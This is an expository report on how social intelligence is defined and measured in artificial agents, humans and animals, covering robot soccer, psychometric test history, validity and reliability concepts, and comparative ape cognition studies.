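# Defining and Measuring Social Intelligence in Artificial Agents

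## What a test of social intelligence has to do

Social intelligence is, roughly, the ability to do well among other agents. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a chimpanzee, a robot or a chatbot. Psychologists have studied social intelligence in people for more than a century, and researchers in animal behaviour, economics and AI have each developed their own definitions and tests. None of these tests has become a standard that works for people, animals and machines alike. Much of the difficulty is that tasks that require social intelligence nearly always require other abilities too, such as reading, memory or balance.

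B-Human, a team of humanoid robots from Bremen, won every soccer competition it entered in 2026, by scores such as 10:0 and 24:0. We can't tell from these scores whether the robots read other players well or mostly run fast and predict the ball, even though soccer looks like a social game, with teammates to work with and opponents to outwit.

*B-Human '26*, by the team's developers (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026), describes software that does some of each. Every robot keeps several estimates of the ball's position and motion, picks the most probable one, and uses a model of friction to work out where a rolling ball will stop. It locates its teammates largely from the positions and destinations they send over a wireless network, combined with what its own camera detects. It has much less information about opponents, because it tracks only those it has seen recently and the robots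 do not share these sightings. Even so, a defender places itself between a dangerous opponent and the goal, and a robot choosing a pass takes account of opponents near the ball's path. The team changes formation based on where the ball is and how many of its own players are on the field, not on any estimate of what the other side is planning.

The developers credit the wins to their mature software for team play and passing, and also to new walking and kicking skills, which let the robots reach two metres per second and contest the ball anywhere. Nobody can tell from a 24:0 score how much each contributed.

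We can learn a bit more by ignoring the score and looking at what changes a player's behaviour. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained simulated humanoids to play two-a-side football. They then took a game situation, moved one object to a random spot on the pitch, left everything else alone, and measured how far the player's probabilities for its next action shifted. (Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.) After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed a player's behaviour 40 times as much as moving its teammate, and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. Late in training, those ratios had fallen below 5 and 10 respectively. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), which introduced this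 check, also reports that the ball mattered most and that players learned to use a teammate before they paid much attention to opponents.

So the simulated players did come to respond to one another. But this check doesn't measure how well they responded, since a robot that fled from every opponent would also do very well on it.

### Ability, definition, test and score

Arguments about whether a robot has social intelligence often confuse four things: the ability, its definition, the test, and the score. People have only a loose shared idea of the ability. A definition narrows that idea to something specific enough to look for, a test is a procedure that somebody can carry out, and the score is the test's result. In the soccer case, the ability might be reading other players, and a definition might be "winning often, alongside and against a stated range of players". The test is a tournament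 with its rules and fixtures, and the score is 24:0.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same four levels, borrowed from political science, to AI systems, and call them the background concept, systematized concept, measurement instrument and measurement. They keep the levels separate because people dispute them in different ways. Suppose one critic of the soccer result objects that winning isn't what social intelligence means, because a generous loser may have more of it. Another accepts the definition but doubts that a handful of matches against weak teams can show that the winners meet it. More matches against better teams might satisfy the second critic but wouldn't address the first critic's objection.

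AI researchers often leave both disputes unresolved. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence that the tasks measured the thing defined.

### Agents, environments and rewards

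To define social intelligence for people, animals and programs at once, one needs a description of behaviour that fits them all. The usual one comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. It divides the world into an agent and an environment, which take turns. The environment gives the agent an observation, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is a number that scores what has just happened. Then the cycle starts again. Two rounds look like this:

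*o*₁ *a*₁ *r*₁ *o*₂ *a*₂ *r*₂

On this account, an agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given its past observations, actions and rewards. Its performance is its average reward over many steps. A chimpanzee that gets food for pulling the correct rope fits this description, and so does a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) extends the loop to several agents. The environment now has slots, such as goalkeeper or first player, and one agent fills each slot. At every step, each agent receives its own observation, all of them act, and each receives its own reward. The important change is that each agent's reward can now depend on what *everyone* has done, so an agent can repeat the same actions and do better or worse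 because another agent behaved differently.

This scheme treats the agents as separate from the environment. Noughts and crosses, for example, is an environment with two slots, and it stays the same whoever plays. The line-up is the ordered list of agents that fill the slots. A tester can keep the game fixed and change the line-up, or the reverse. The evaluated agent is the person, animal or program whose ability is being tested, and every other agent in the game, ally or opponent, is a co-player.

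Game theory has terms for how players' interests relate. In a zero-sum game, the rewards of all players add up to zero, so whatever one gains the others lose. In a general-sum game, the total can vary, and everyone may gain or lose together. Agents compete when they seek the same rewards and one's gain comes at another's expense, and they cooperate when they share rewards. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use "team" for the strictest kind of sharing, in which several slots receive identical rewards at every step. In soccer, players cooperate within each team and compete with the other team. Cooperation is possible even in a zero-sum game with three or more players, since two of them can work together against a third.

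A single co-player can make a task much harder. In *Vision-Based Dribbling for Humanoid Soccer via Privileged Representation Learning*, Maiorana, Spagnoli and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to dribble a ball to a target. It succeeded in all 50 trials on an empty field, in 48 of 50 with a stationary obstacle near its path, and in 23 of 50 when an attacker that chased the ball replaced the obstacle.

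That drop is weak evidence of how badly the robot reads opponents. The attacker was only a short script that moved towards the ball at a fixed speed, so the robot had little to infer about its intentions. Of the 27 failures, 26 were falls, so a robot with identical perception and better balance might have scored far higher.

### Validity, contamination and reliability

Psychologists have names for this problem, which a driving test illustrates. The test is meant to show whether somebody can drive safely. If the examiner gives every instruction aloud in English, a candidate who drives superbly but knows little English may miss turnings, hesitate at junctions and fail.

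Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and the driving test has little of it for this candidate. The test is contaminated, meaning that the score depends on an ability other than the one being tested, in this case understanding English. Robot soccer is contaminated as a measure of social intelligence because scores also depend on predicting the ball's movement, and the dribbling trials are contaminated because scores also depend on balance. Contamination is also common in tests of language models. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of the benchmarks in their review required answers in a set format, which a model can get wrong even when its answer is correct.

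A test can also lack validity because it covers too little. For example, an examiner who holds a driving test entirely in a car park can't see how the candidate handles a roundabout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard terms for both faults, "construct underrepresentation" for a test that is too narrow and "construct-irrelevant variance" for what this report calls contamination. Correcting the first fault can worsen the second, because the obvious way to broaden a test is to add more varied tasks, and each new task brings its own demands unrelated to social intelligence.

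Reliability is a different property. A test is reliable if its result comes close to the value that unlimited testing, over everything the definition covers, would give. A single ten-minute drive is not very reliable, because so much depends on whether a cyclist happens to swerve. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo measure the error as the average squared gap between the test result and that ideal value, which splits into two parts:

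test error = bias² + variance

Variance is the scatter in results from one sitting to the next, and longer or more numerous drives reduce it. Bias is a consistent error in one direction. An examiner who tests only on quiet Sunday mornings will overrate the candidates however many drives they take, and has to test at busier times to correct this. In the dribbling experiment, the 46% success rate over 50 trials has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that the attacker made the task harder, but far too imprecise to rank two similar robots. Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

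A test can be reliable without being valid. The candidate with little English would consistently fail the spoken test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, makes the same point about benchmarks, which can give reproducible scores while covering too little of their subject.

### Two routes to a test

Researchers have gone about building tests of social intelligence in two main ways.

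The task-list route is to choose traits or tasks that people already regard as social, measure each one, and add up the results. For humans the list might include putting the parts of a story in order, choosing the best ending for a joke, or matching an emotion to a face; for animals it might include making eye contact. Many such tasks are short and have an answer key, and a pencil-and-paper version can be done alone. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo object that the tasks do not follow from any definition. The tasks are on the list because decades of observation have associated them with social life, so it is hard to say whether the list is complete or whether a given item belongs on it. This is a weakness, though not obviously a fatal one, since people built useful thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat.

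The definition-first route states what the ability is and derives tests from that definition. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define social intelligence as expected performance among other agents, over a weighted range of environments and co-players. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012), a forerunner of this work, points out that such a test is unusual because the other agents are part of it, acting and collecting rewards of their own. In an interview or the Turing test, where a judge questions a machine and tries to tell it from a human, the other party asks the questions.

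If social intelligence is defined as performance, then generosity, openness and charm count only if they raise the evaluated agent's reward. An agent that everybody enjoys having around but that earns little reward is sociable but not socially intelligent by this definition.

The score also depends on which co-players the agent is tested with. To track the progress of their simulated footballers, Liu and colleagues had to assemble 13 evaluation players of different strengths and styles, which they kept out of the training. A different 13 might have produced a different ranking. The definition also can't be used directly as a test, because it may range over infinitely many games and co-players, while a tester has time for only a finite number. The tester has to choose a sample, which raises all the questions about reliability again.

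A test that starts from a definition can still be contaminated by abilities that aren't social. If soccer is one of the environments, an agent that is better at predicting the ball's movement earns more reward and so gets a higher score. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo reject robot soccer as a valid test for this reason.

Either route might fail to separate social ability from general intelligence, meaning ability that shows up across many kinds of task, including tasks with no other agents in them. The tests might be too crude, or there might be little to separate, because whatever makes an agent good at other things also makes it good with other agents. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo allow for an odder possibility, that general intelligence is the special case of social intelligence in which the other agents don't matter much.

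Recent evidence from AI suggests that the separation will be hard to achieve. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If reasoning tests measure reasoning and knowledge tests measure knowledge, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. The researchers often found no such difference for abilities of this kind. One benchmark meant to measure social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. Poor tests and closely linked abilities would produce much the same pattern, so these correlations can't show which explanation is right.

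A test that isolated social ability would give different scores to two robot teams with the same legs, cameras and ball tracking if one team was better at predicting what other players will do. It would give the same score to two teams that were equally good at this and differed only in how well they predicted a rolling ball.

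## Social intelligence as a human ability

Most psychological research on social intelligence goes back to a magazine article, Thorndike's *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), which divided intelligence into three kinds: mechanical, for dealing with things such as guns and boats; abstract, for ideas and symbols; and social, for people. Thorndike expected people to perform fairly evenly within each kind and much less evenly across them, a claim psychologists have spent a century testing. For example, he thought a man who succeeded as a politician would usually have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence trickster, while the best mechanic in a factory might fail as its foreman.

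### Four definitions

Thorndike's definition of social intelligence covers both understanding and handling people. Some later psychologists kept both parts, some kept only one, and others denied that social intelligence is a separate ability.

| Source | Definition | Understanding or behaviour? | Terms left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike (1920) | The ability "to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", and so to act wisely in human relations | Both | "manage", "wisely" |
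| Moss and Hunt (1927) | "The ability to get along with others" | Behaviour | "get along" |
| Vernon (1933) | Getting along with people and being at ease in society, knowing about social matters, responding to others in a group, and having insight into the moods and personalities of friends and strangers | Both | "ease", "social matters", "insight" |
| Wechsler (1958) | General intelligence applied to social situations | Neither in particular | "general intelligence", "social situations" |

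A confidence trickster understands and manages people very well, so he meets Thorndike's definition, except perhaps for the requirement to act wisely. Someone who is pleasant to everybody but has no idea what they are thinking meets Moss and Hunt's definition but only part of Thorndike's. David Wechsler, who devised widely used IQ tests for adults, considered social intelligence to be general intelligence applied to people, not a separate ability. If he was right, a good IQ test already measures most of it.

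Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo object that the older definitions don't lead to a clear measurement procedure, because each relies on other concepts that need defining. "Wisely" is probably the worst of these, because two observers could agree on everything a foreman said to a worker and on how the worker reacted, and still disagree about whether the foreman had acted wisely.

Many researchers left behaviour out of their definitions of social intelligence. Wedeck (1947) defined it as the ability to judge people's feelings, moods and motives correctly, and Cantor and Kihlstrom (1987) defined it as a person's stock of knowledge about the social world. In *Social Intelligence*, Weis and Süß (2005) reviewed the field and found that only Thorndike and Vernon had explicitly included both understanding and behaviour. Understanding is easier to test than behaviour, since a question about what somebody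 feels can have a correct answer.

### How to look for a separate ability

Psychologists usually check whether a new test of social intelligence measures anything new by correlating its scores with scores on other tests. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship. A low correlation with an IQ test proves little, because random scores would also have a low correlation with IQ. A moderate correlation doesn't rule out a distinct ability, because nearly all mental tests correlate with one another. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, put the typical correlation between different mental abilities at 0.30 to 0.50.

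So psychologists compare tests much as Desai and colleagues compared AI benchmarks. Social tests should correlate more strongly with one another (convergent validity) than with tests of vocabulary or reasoning (discriminant validity). Factor analysis is a statistical method that extends this comparison to many tests at once by finding a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would account for all the correlations. A distinct social ability should appear as a factor that the social tests share and the other tests mostly don't.

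### The George Washington test

Thorndike was pessimistic about testing social intelligence. He suggested showing a child photographs and asking which lady was worried, or which was saying "I will not", but he doubted that pictures could stand in for real people. Social intelligence, he wrote, "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory", because exercising it requires human beings to respond to and time to adapt the response.

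Within a few years Moss, Hunt and their colleagues produced a paper test anyway, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. In the revised short version, people choose the best solution to a social problem, pick out faces they studied earlier, answer true-or-false questions about human behaviour, name the mental state behind a statement, and choose the best ending for a joke. Moss and Hunt analysed 7,000 people's scores in *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, published in Scientific American.

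Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, and Saul Stein reviewed the evidence in 1937 and concluded that the test depended so heavily on working with words and ideas that differences in abstract intelligence swamped any differences in social intelligence. Later figures also suggest that verbal ability contaminates the test, much as knowledge of English contaminated the driving test. Weis and Süß cite correlations of up to 0.70 with verbal ability, and no evidence that the test converges with other measures of social intelligence. In one study in Bryan and Mayer's collection, of 646 people, the test's correlation with reading comprehension was 0.78 after correction for random error, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

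By 1960 most leading specialists in mental testing had dismissed the idea of social intelligence. Lee Cronbach, one of the most influential, wrote that "this line of approach is fruitless". Frank Landy, a later sceptic, described the research up to the early 1960s in the Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story* as a "largely mindless" search for anything that correlated with a popular but badly conceived test.

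That is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't show that the ability is missing. If researchers spent forty years looking for social intelligence with a reading test, their failure to find it is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Understanding against behaviour

Two later studies reached opposite conclusions, largely because they measured different things. Keating (1978) gave 117 people three written tests of social ability and three tests of verbal and nonverbal reasoning. In one of the social tests, the Chapin Social Insight Test, people choose the best explanation or solution for a social problem. The social tests correlated no more strongly with one another than with the reasoning tests, and no social factor emerged. The social tests also predicted how well people functioned socially, as judged by their peers, no better than the reasoning tests did.

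Ford and Tisak (1983) used behaviour as their criterion. They studied more than 600 high-school students, whose conduct in an interview they rated for such things as speaking effectively, responding to the questions and using appropriate nonverbal behaviour. They added reports of social skill from the students themselves and from others. This time the social measures did correlate more strongly with one another than with academic ability, and they formed a factor of their own. (Economists later took behaviour as their criterion too, judging people by what their teams achieve.)

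The same split can appear within one instrument. *Interpersonal Competence, Social Intelligence, and General Ability*, from the Educational Testing Service, used filmed exchanges between a subordinate and a superior. College students described each situation and also replied aloud in the superior's place. The accuracy of their descriptions was so closely tied to general ability that it defined the general-ability factor. The effectiveness of their replies didn't appear on any factor, so it was separate from both general ability and the other measures of social intelligence.

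Ratings of behaviour have their own contamination, even though behaviour may seem the better criterion because it is what most people care about. A confident student may impress the interviewer, the teacher and the other students, and their agreement will then look like evidence of an ability. Brown and Anthony (1990) collected self-ratings and peer ratings of both social behaviour and personality, and also tested general ability. Their analysis produced one factor for the ability test, one for all the peer ratings, and one for all the self-ratings. The ratings grouped by who gave them, not by whether they described social behaviour or personality.

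### Separating the ability from the method

Two tests may correlate because they draw on the same ability, or because they share a method, such as written questions or ratings by friends. The multitrait-multimethod design is a way to tell these apart. A small version works like this:

1. The researcher chooses at least two abilities, here social understanding and reasoning, and at least two methods, here written questions and pictures.
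2. The researcher builds a test for every combination, which makes four tests, and gives all four to the same people.
3. The researcher compares the correlations. Suppose the written and pictorial tests of social understanding correlate at 0.6, while the written test of social understanding and the written test of reasoning correlate at 0.3. Then the ability matters more than the format. If the two numbers are swapped, the written "social" test is probably measuring reading more than anything social.
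4. With enough tests, the researcher fits a model that splits each score into parts:

score = ability part + method part + remainder

The remainder is random error plus whatever is specific to that one test. The researcher can then estimate how strongly the two abilities correlate with the effect of the shared method removed.

Wong and colleagues (1995) used verbal tests, nonverbal tests, self-reports and reports by others to measure academic ability, social perception, and how well people handled a first conversation with someone of the opposite sex. Social perception correlated more strongly with academic ability (0.67) than with the conversation measure (0.54).

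Results from other studies of this type depend on which part of social intelligence the researchers tested. Jones and Day (1997) counted how many interpretations people could give of ambiguous social scenes. They found that this skill was separate from academic problem-solving, but social knowledge was not. Lee and colleagues (2000), using different tests, did separate social knowledge from academic ability.

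Weis and Süß point out that these studies mix performance tests with self-reports, which makes the resulting factors hard to interpret. In their own study, they derived the social factors only from performance tests, which used text, pictures and video. Social understanding, social memory and social knowledge formed three distinct factors, which correlated at 0.42 to 0.50 after the researchers accounted for verbal content. These factors were also separable from academic intelligence and did not converge with self-reported social skills, which mostly reflected personality.

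### The Magdeburg test

The same group made the most careful attempt to build a test on these principles. In *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct*, Weis (2008) crossed three abilities (social understanding, social memory and social perception) with four kinds of material (written language, spoken language, pictures and video).

To test social understanding, Weis recorded real people, some of them friends and relatives, in everyday situations. The test taker reads, hears or watches scenes from one person's life and rates that person's feelings, thoughts and relationships with the others present on a seven-point scale. Answers are scored against what the recorded person reported. In the memory tasks, people recall socially relevant details of a scene. In the perception tasks, they press a key as soon as they notice something specified in advance,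 such as eye contact or a touch.

Weis gave the test to two groups, along with a broad German intelligence test.

| Correlation between | 126 students | 182 adults aged 23 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Social understanding and reasoning | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Social memory and ordinary memory | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social understanding and social memory | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Social understanding is clearly distinct from reasoning here, and unreliable scoring can't easily explain the result, because the understanding tasks were reasonably consistent in the adult sample (0.75 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 means no random error). Social memory is closer to ordinary memory than to social understanding, so remembering things about people seems to depend largely on general memory. The adult data did not support an overall social factor above social understanding and social memory.

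It is also unclear what the understanding tasks do measure. In the adult sample, scores on the social tasks did not correlate as expected with scores on an existing test of sensitivity to nonverbal signals. The scoring is debatable too, since the recorded people may have misjudged or misreported their own feelings, and a test taker who happens to resemble one of them could do well by answering how they themselves would feel. Test takers may also ignore the face and voice and work out the answer from the situation, an issue that *The Cue is the Key* (2015) addressed. *Social Understanding*, the University of Wuppertal's description of current research there, lists finding and justifying the correct response among the major challenges.

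### What 87 studies add up to

Bryan and Mayer pooled 2,322 correlations from 87 studies, most of which sampled college students, with about 24,600 participants in total. They sorted the tests into "people-centred", "thing-centred" (such as arithmetic, spatial puzzles and abstract reasoning) and mixed (such as vocabulary and reading). People-centred tests correlated at 0.43 with one another, 0.36 with mixed tests and 0.29 with thing-centred tests. A distinct ability should produce this pattern, and Bryan and Mayer conclude that the distinction is real.

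However, their people-centred group contains more than social intelligence. It also includes emotional intelligence, which covers skills such as naming the emotion in a face, and personal intelligence, the ability to understand personality in oneself and others. The results look different with the social and emotional tests apart:

| Average correlation with | Social intelligence tests | Emotional intelligence tests |
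|---|---|---|
| Other tests of the same kind | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Vocabulary and verbal knowledge | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Spatial ability | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Emotional intelligence tests correlate clearly more strongly with one another than with verbal knowledge. Social intelligence tests correlate at least as strongly with verbal knowledge (0.38) as with one another (0.33), though the margins of error overlap, so the correlation with verbal knowledge may not be stronger. They also correlate at only 0.23 with emotional intelligence tests, which should be the tests most closely related to them.

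Bryan and Mayer adjusted all these figures for random error, which makes unrelated-looking tests look more alike:

adjusted correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Social intelligence tests had an average reliability of 0.63. For two tests with that reliability, an adjusted correlation of 0.33 corresponds to an observed correlation of about 0.21, so someone who did well on one would have only a slightly better than average chance of doing well on the other. Personal intelligence looks more promising, with a correlation of 0.70 with emotional intelligence, but that figure is based on three correlations from 352 people.

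### How strong is the case?

The evidence goes against Wechsler's view that social intelligence is simply general intelligence applied to people. If he were right, social intelligence tests should correlate with reasoning tests about as strongly as tests of reasoning, arithmetic and spatial ability correlate with one another. In Bryan and Mayer's data, those thing-centred tests correlate with one another at 0.74 and with social intelligence tests at 0.22 to 0.30. Bryan and Mayer say that this conflicts with Cronbach's worry that social intelligence merges into general intelligence.

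The sceptics have a better argument, though. Someone has to show that the ability exists, and tests that correlate weakly with everything, including one another, don't show this. Adjusting for random error doesn't help, because it doesn't remove what is peculiar to each test, such as a taste for a certain kind of joke.

Defenders of the idea blame the tests. *New Findings About Social Intelligence* (2013), a paper on the Magdeburg test, suggests that the poor results may come from vague concepts and a shortage of reliable tests with nonverbal material. Blaming the tests was reasonable in 1937, and the argument still has some force because much of the older evidence comes from written tests. But it weakens as the tests improve. The Magdeburg test, which uses real people, sound and video, separated social understanding from reasoning but did not establish that social understanding, memory and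 perception belong together.

The case for a single social ability, on which people differ as they do in general intelligence, is therefore weak. It is much stronger for some narrower abilities, particularly recognising emotions and perhaps understanding personality. A high score on a test of one of these narrower abilities gives little reason to expect a high score on a different kind of social test. This also applies when researchers give these human tests to language models.

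Some of the best evidence for the narrower abilities comes from what they predict about people's lives. Bryan and Mayer cite studies in which adding personal intelligence to verbal, quantitative and spatial ability improved predictions of the quality of people's relationships and their performance in people-centred college courses. They warn that this could be a statistical artefact, since adding any reliable test to an imperfect set can improve a prediction a little. But personal intelligence did not improve predictions for science and engineering courses, where such an artefact should also have appeared.

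## Social intelligence in animals

Tests on animals can't rely on reading or vocabulary, so they avoid the confounding by verbal ability that undermined the George Washington test. They also let researchers compare species. If one species matches another at handling objects but does much worse at dealing with other individuals, that is evidence that the two abilities are distinct.

### Why group life might demand intelligence

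Humphrey (1976) proposed in *The social function of intellect* that apes use their intelligence to deal with one another. Apes solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories but seem to have little use for this ability when finding food or avoiding predators in the wild. Chimpanzees learn to fish for termites by trial and error or by copying one another. The gorillas that Humphrey watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play. Natural selection tends to eliminate abilities that consume resources but bring no benefit, so apes presumably use their intelligence for something else.

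An ape competing with a rival has to deal with the rival changing its plans in response, a problem it doesn't face when climbing a fruit tree. Humphrey compared social life to chess, in which a player has to think through possible moves and the replies to each. He also argued that the evolution of intelligence is self-reinforcing. If cleverer animals outwit their neighbours and leave more offspring, the next generation has cleverer neighbours to deal with.

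The social brain hypothesis holds that primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with complicated groups. Primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups or have larger circles of grooming partners, which *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) describes as the main evidence for the hypothesis. But this correlation doesn't show which skills the extra brain tissue supports. Some theorists think a primate's hardest problem is finding food, which may be seasonal or difficult to extract.

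Humphrey recognised that his thesis required more socially complex species to be more intelligent, and that there was no agreed measure of social complexity or intelligence. Wolves and orangutans already looked like exceptions, since wolves have complex groups but perhaps less intelligence, and orangutans the reverse. He called for a laboratory test of "social skill" in which an animal could reach its goal only by adapting to conditions that its own actions partly changed. The animal's partner might be a "social robot". He expected this test to also measure high-level intelligence, so his theory doesn't imply that social intelligence is a separate ability. General intelligence may have evolved for social reasons and then proved useful for other problems.

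The link between social life and social skill is still hard to demonstrate. Barbary macaques live in fairly tolerant groups, while rhesus macaques live in strict hierarchies. Yet *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) reports that similar shares of the two species passed a test of following another's gaze, 50% of Barbary macaques and 40% of rhesus macaques. Comparing two species isn't enough to establish whether the link exists, and living in a strict hierarchy may take as much thought as living in a tolerant group.

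### Children and apes on the same tasks

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Children of that age can talk but have had no schooling. A human experimenter tested each ape or child individually for three to five hours spread over several days.

The researchers wanted to test two explanations of how human minds differ from those of apes. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should outperform the apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from others and taking part in a culture, the children should lead mainly on the social tasks. The table gives the proportion of correct responses.

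| Tasks | Example | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Tracking a reward as its location changes | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | Judging which amount is larger | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| All physical tasks | | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Social learning | Solving a problem after a demonstration | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
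| Communication | Using a person's cues to find a reward | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind | Working out what somebody was trying to do | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| All social tasks | | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

(Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend, and to use it to predict them.)

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and beat them on all three groups of social tasks, as the second explanation predicts. The chimpanzees averaged 0.68 on the physical tasks and 0.36 on the social ones, but this doesn't show that they are worse at social problems. An animal could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks and only a third of the social ones.

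The size of the social gap between children and chimpanzees also depends heavily on social learning, a single task with three trials that accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. Without it, the children's average would be 0.69 and the chimpanzees' 0.49, a much smaller but still clear lead.

The children and chimpanzees tied overall on physical tasks, but they also differed on individual ones. The children did better on three of the four causality tasks, while the chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to reach a reward (0.74 against 0.23). Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human talent may be for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds.

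Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020). The 37 parrots often performed no better than chance, but *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that they did about as well as chimpanzees on the social tasks and worse on the physical ones. Parrots may be as socially intelligent as chimpanzees, but it is at least as likely that the social tasks are too hard to reveal the abilities of either.

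### The species of the tester

A human tested both the children and the apes, so only the children faced a member of their own species. This may not matter much when an ape compares amounts of food, but it could matter a lot when the ape has to read a face or copy an action. De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) made this their main objection in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*. They added that the children heard spoken instructions and sat with a parent, who might have given unconscious hints, while the apes were alone and confined. Apes also learn readily from other apes, and wild chimpanzee groups have their own traditions.

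Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences would also have affected the physical tasks, on which the chimpanzees did about as well as the children. The tester's species could explain the uneven result only if it mattered especially on social tasks, and they saw little sign of that. Wherever possible, they had picked social tasks on which earlier studies had found no substantial difference between human and ape partners. The one study that directly compared human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. The children were also shyer than the apes with new people and objects, and an ape's boldness didn't predict its social score. Herrmann and colleagues also quoted a survey by Boesch, one of the objectors, which concluded that human experimenters did not seem to affect the finding that humans outperform chimpanzees.

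The reply weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. Spoken instructions and a parent's hints might help children more with communication than with counting. Boldness is a poor check, because an ape can be at ease with a human and still find a human face harder to read than an ape's. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. People have bred dogs to live with humans, so the social tasks may partly measure skill with humans in particular.

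In their reply, Herrmann and colleagues also narrowed the original claim about social learning. They said that apes are skilled social learners but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, while children more often copy the exact method. If so, the largest gap in the table partly reflects a preference for copying rather than an ability to learn from others.

Tomasello and Call (2008), two of the original researchers, argued that experiments control for most such problems and that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, compared the field to old IQ comparisons between human groups, which Stephen Jay Gould had criticised because the groups were unequally prepared for the tests. Researchers could settle the point about testers directly by giving the same apes the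 same social tasks with a human partner and with an ape partner, then comparing their scores.

### Whether social skills go together in apes

Species averages can't show whether an ape that is good at one social task tends to be good at others, a pattern psychologists look for in people. Herrmann and colleagues examined this in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities* (2010), a factor analysis of how the 106 chimpanzees and 105 children did on 15 tasks. Both species had a factor for spatial tasks. The children also had separate physical and social factors, while the chimpanzees had only one other factor.

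This suggests, but does not establish, that a distinct social ability is specific to humans. A factor can appear only if individuals differ measurably, and most chimpanzees must have failed all three social-learning trials, since their average score was 0.10. A single round of testing also cannot distinguish a lasting ability from unusually good performance that day.

*Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (Bohn, Eckert and colleagues, 2023) addresses the second problem with tests of 43 apes at Leipzig Zoo, repeated every two weeks for a year and a half. Once random error was removed, lasting differences between individuals explained more than 75% of the variation in scores. Scores on the only social task, following a person's gaze, generally had the weakest correlations with scores on the other tasks.

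A follow-up by the same group, *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), included several social tasks and 48 apes. The nonsocial tasks correlated substantially with one another, but the social tasks did not correlate with one another or with the nonsocial tasks. In adult humans, scores on different social intelligence tests are related, but only weakly.

Unreliable tasks could produce the same pattern, because random error weakens correlations. *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that reliability in the 2026 study ranged from very low to acceptable. In *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Manuel Bohn, who led the study, told the Association for Psychological Science that the field has no assessment tools built specifically for great apes. So apes may have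 several unrelated social skills, or the tasks, which reflect human ideas of what is social, may miss the skills that do correlate.

### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Herrmann's battery includes gaze following under theory of mind, although an ape could look where a person looks without understanding that the person sees something. Researchers have argued over such cases since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They showed one language-trained chimpanzee pictures of people with problems, such as a shuttered door, and it often chose a picture of the solution, such as a key. But *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022) points out that the chimpanzee might just have associated doors with keys.

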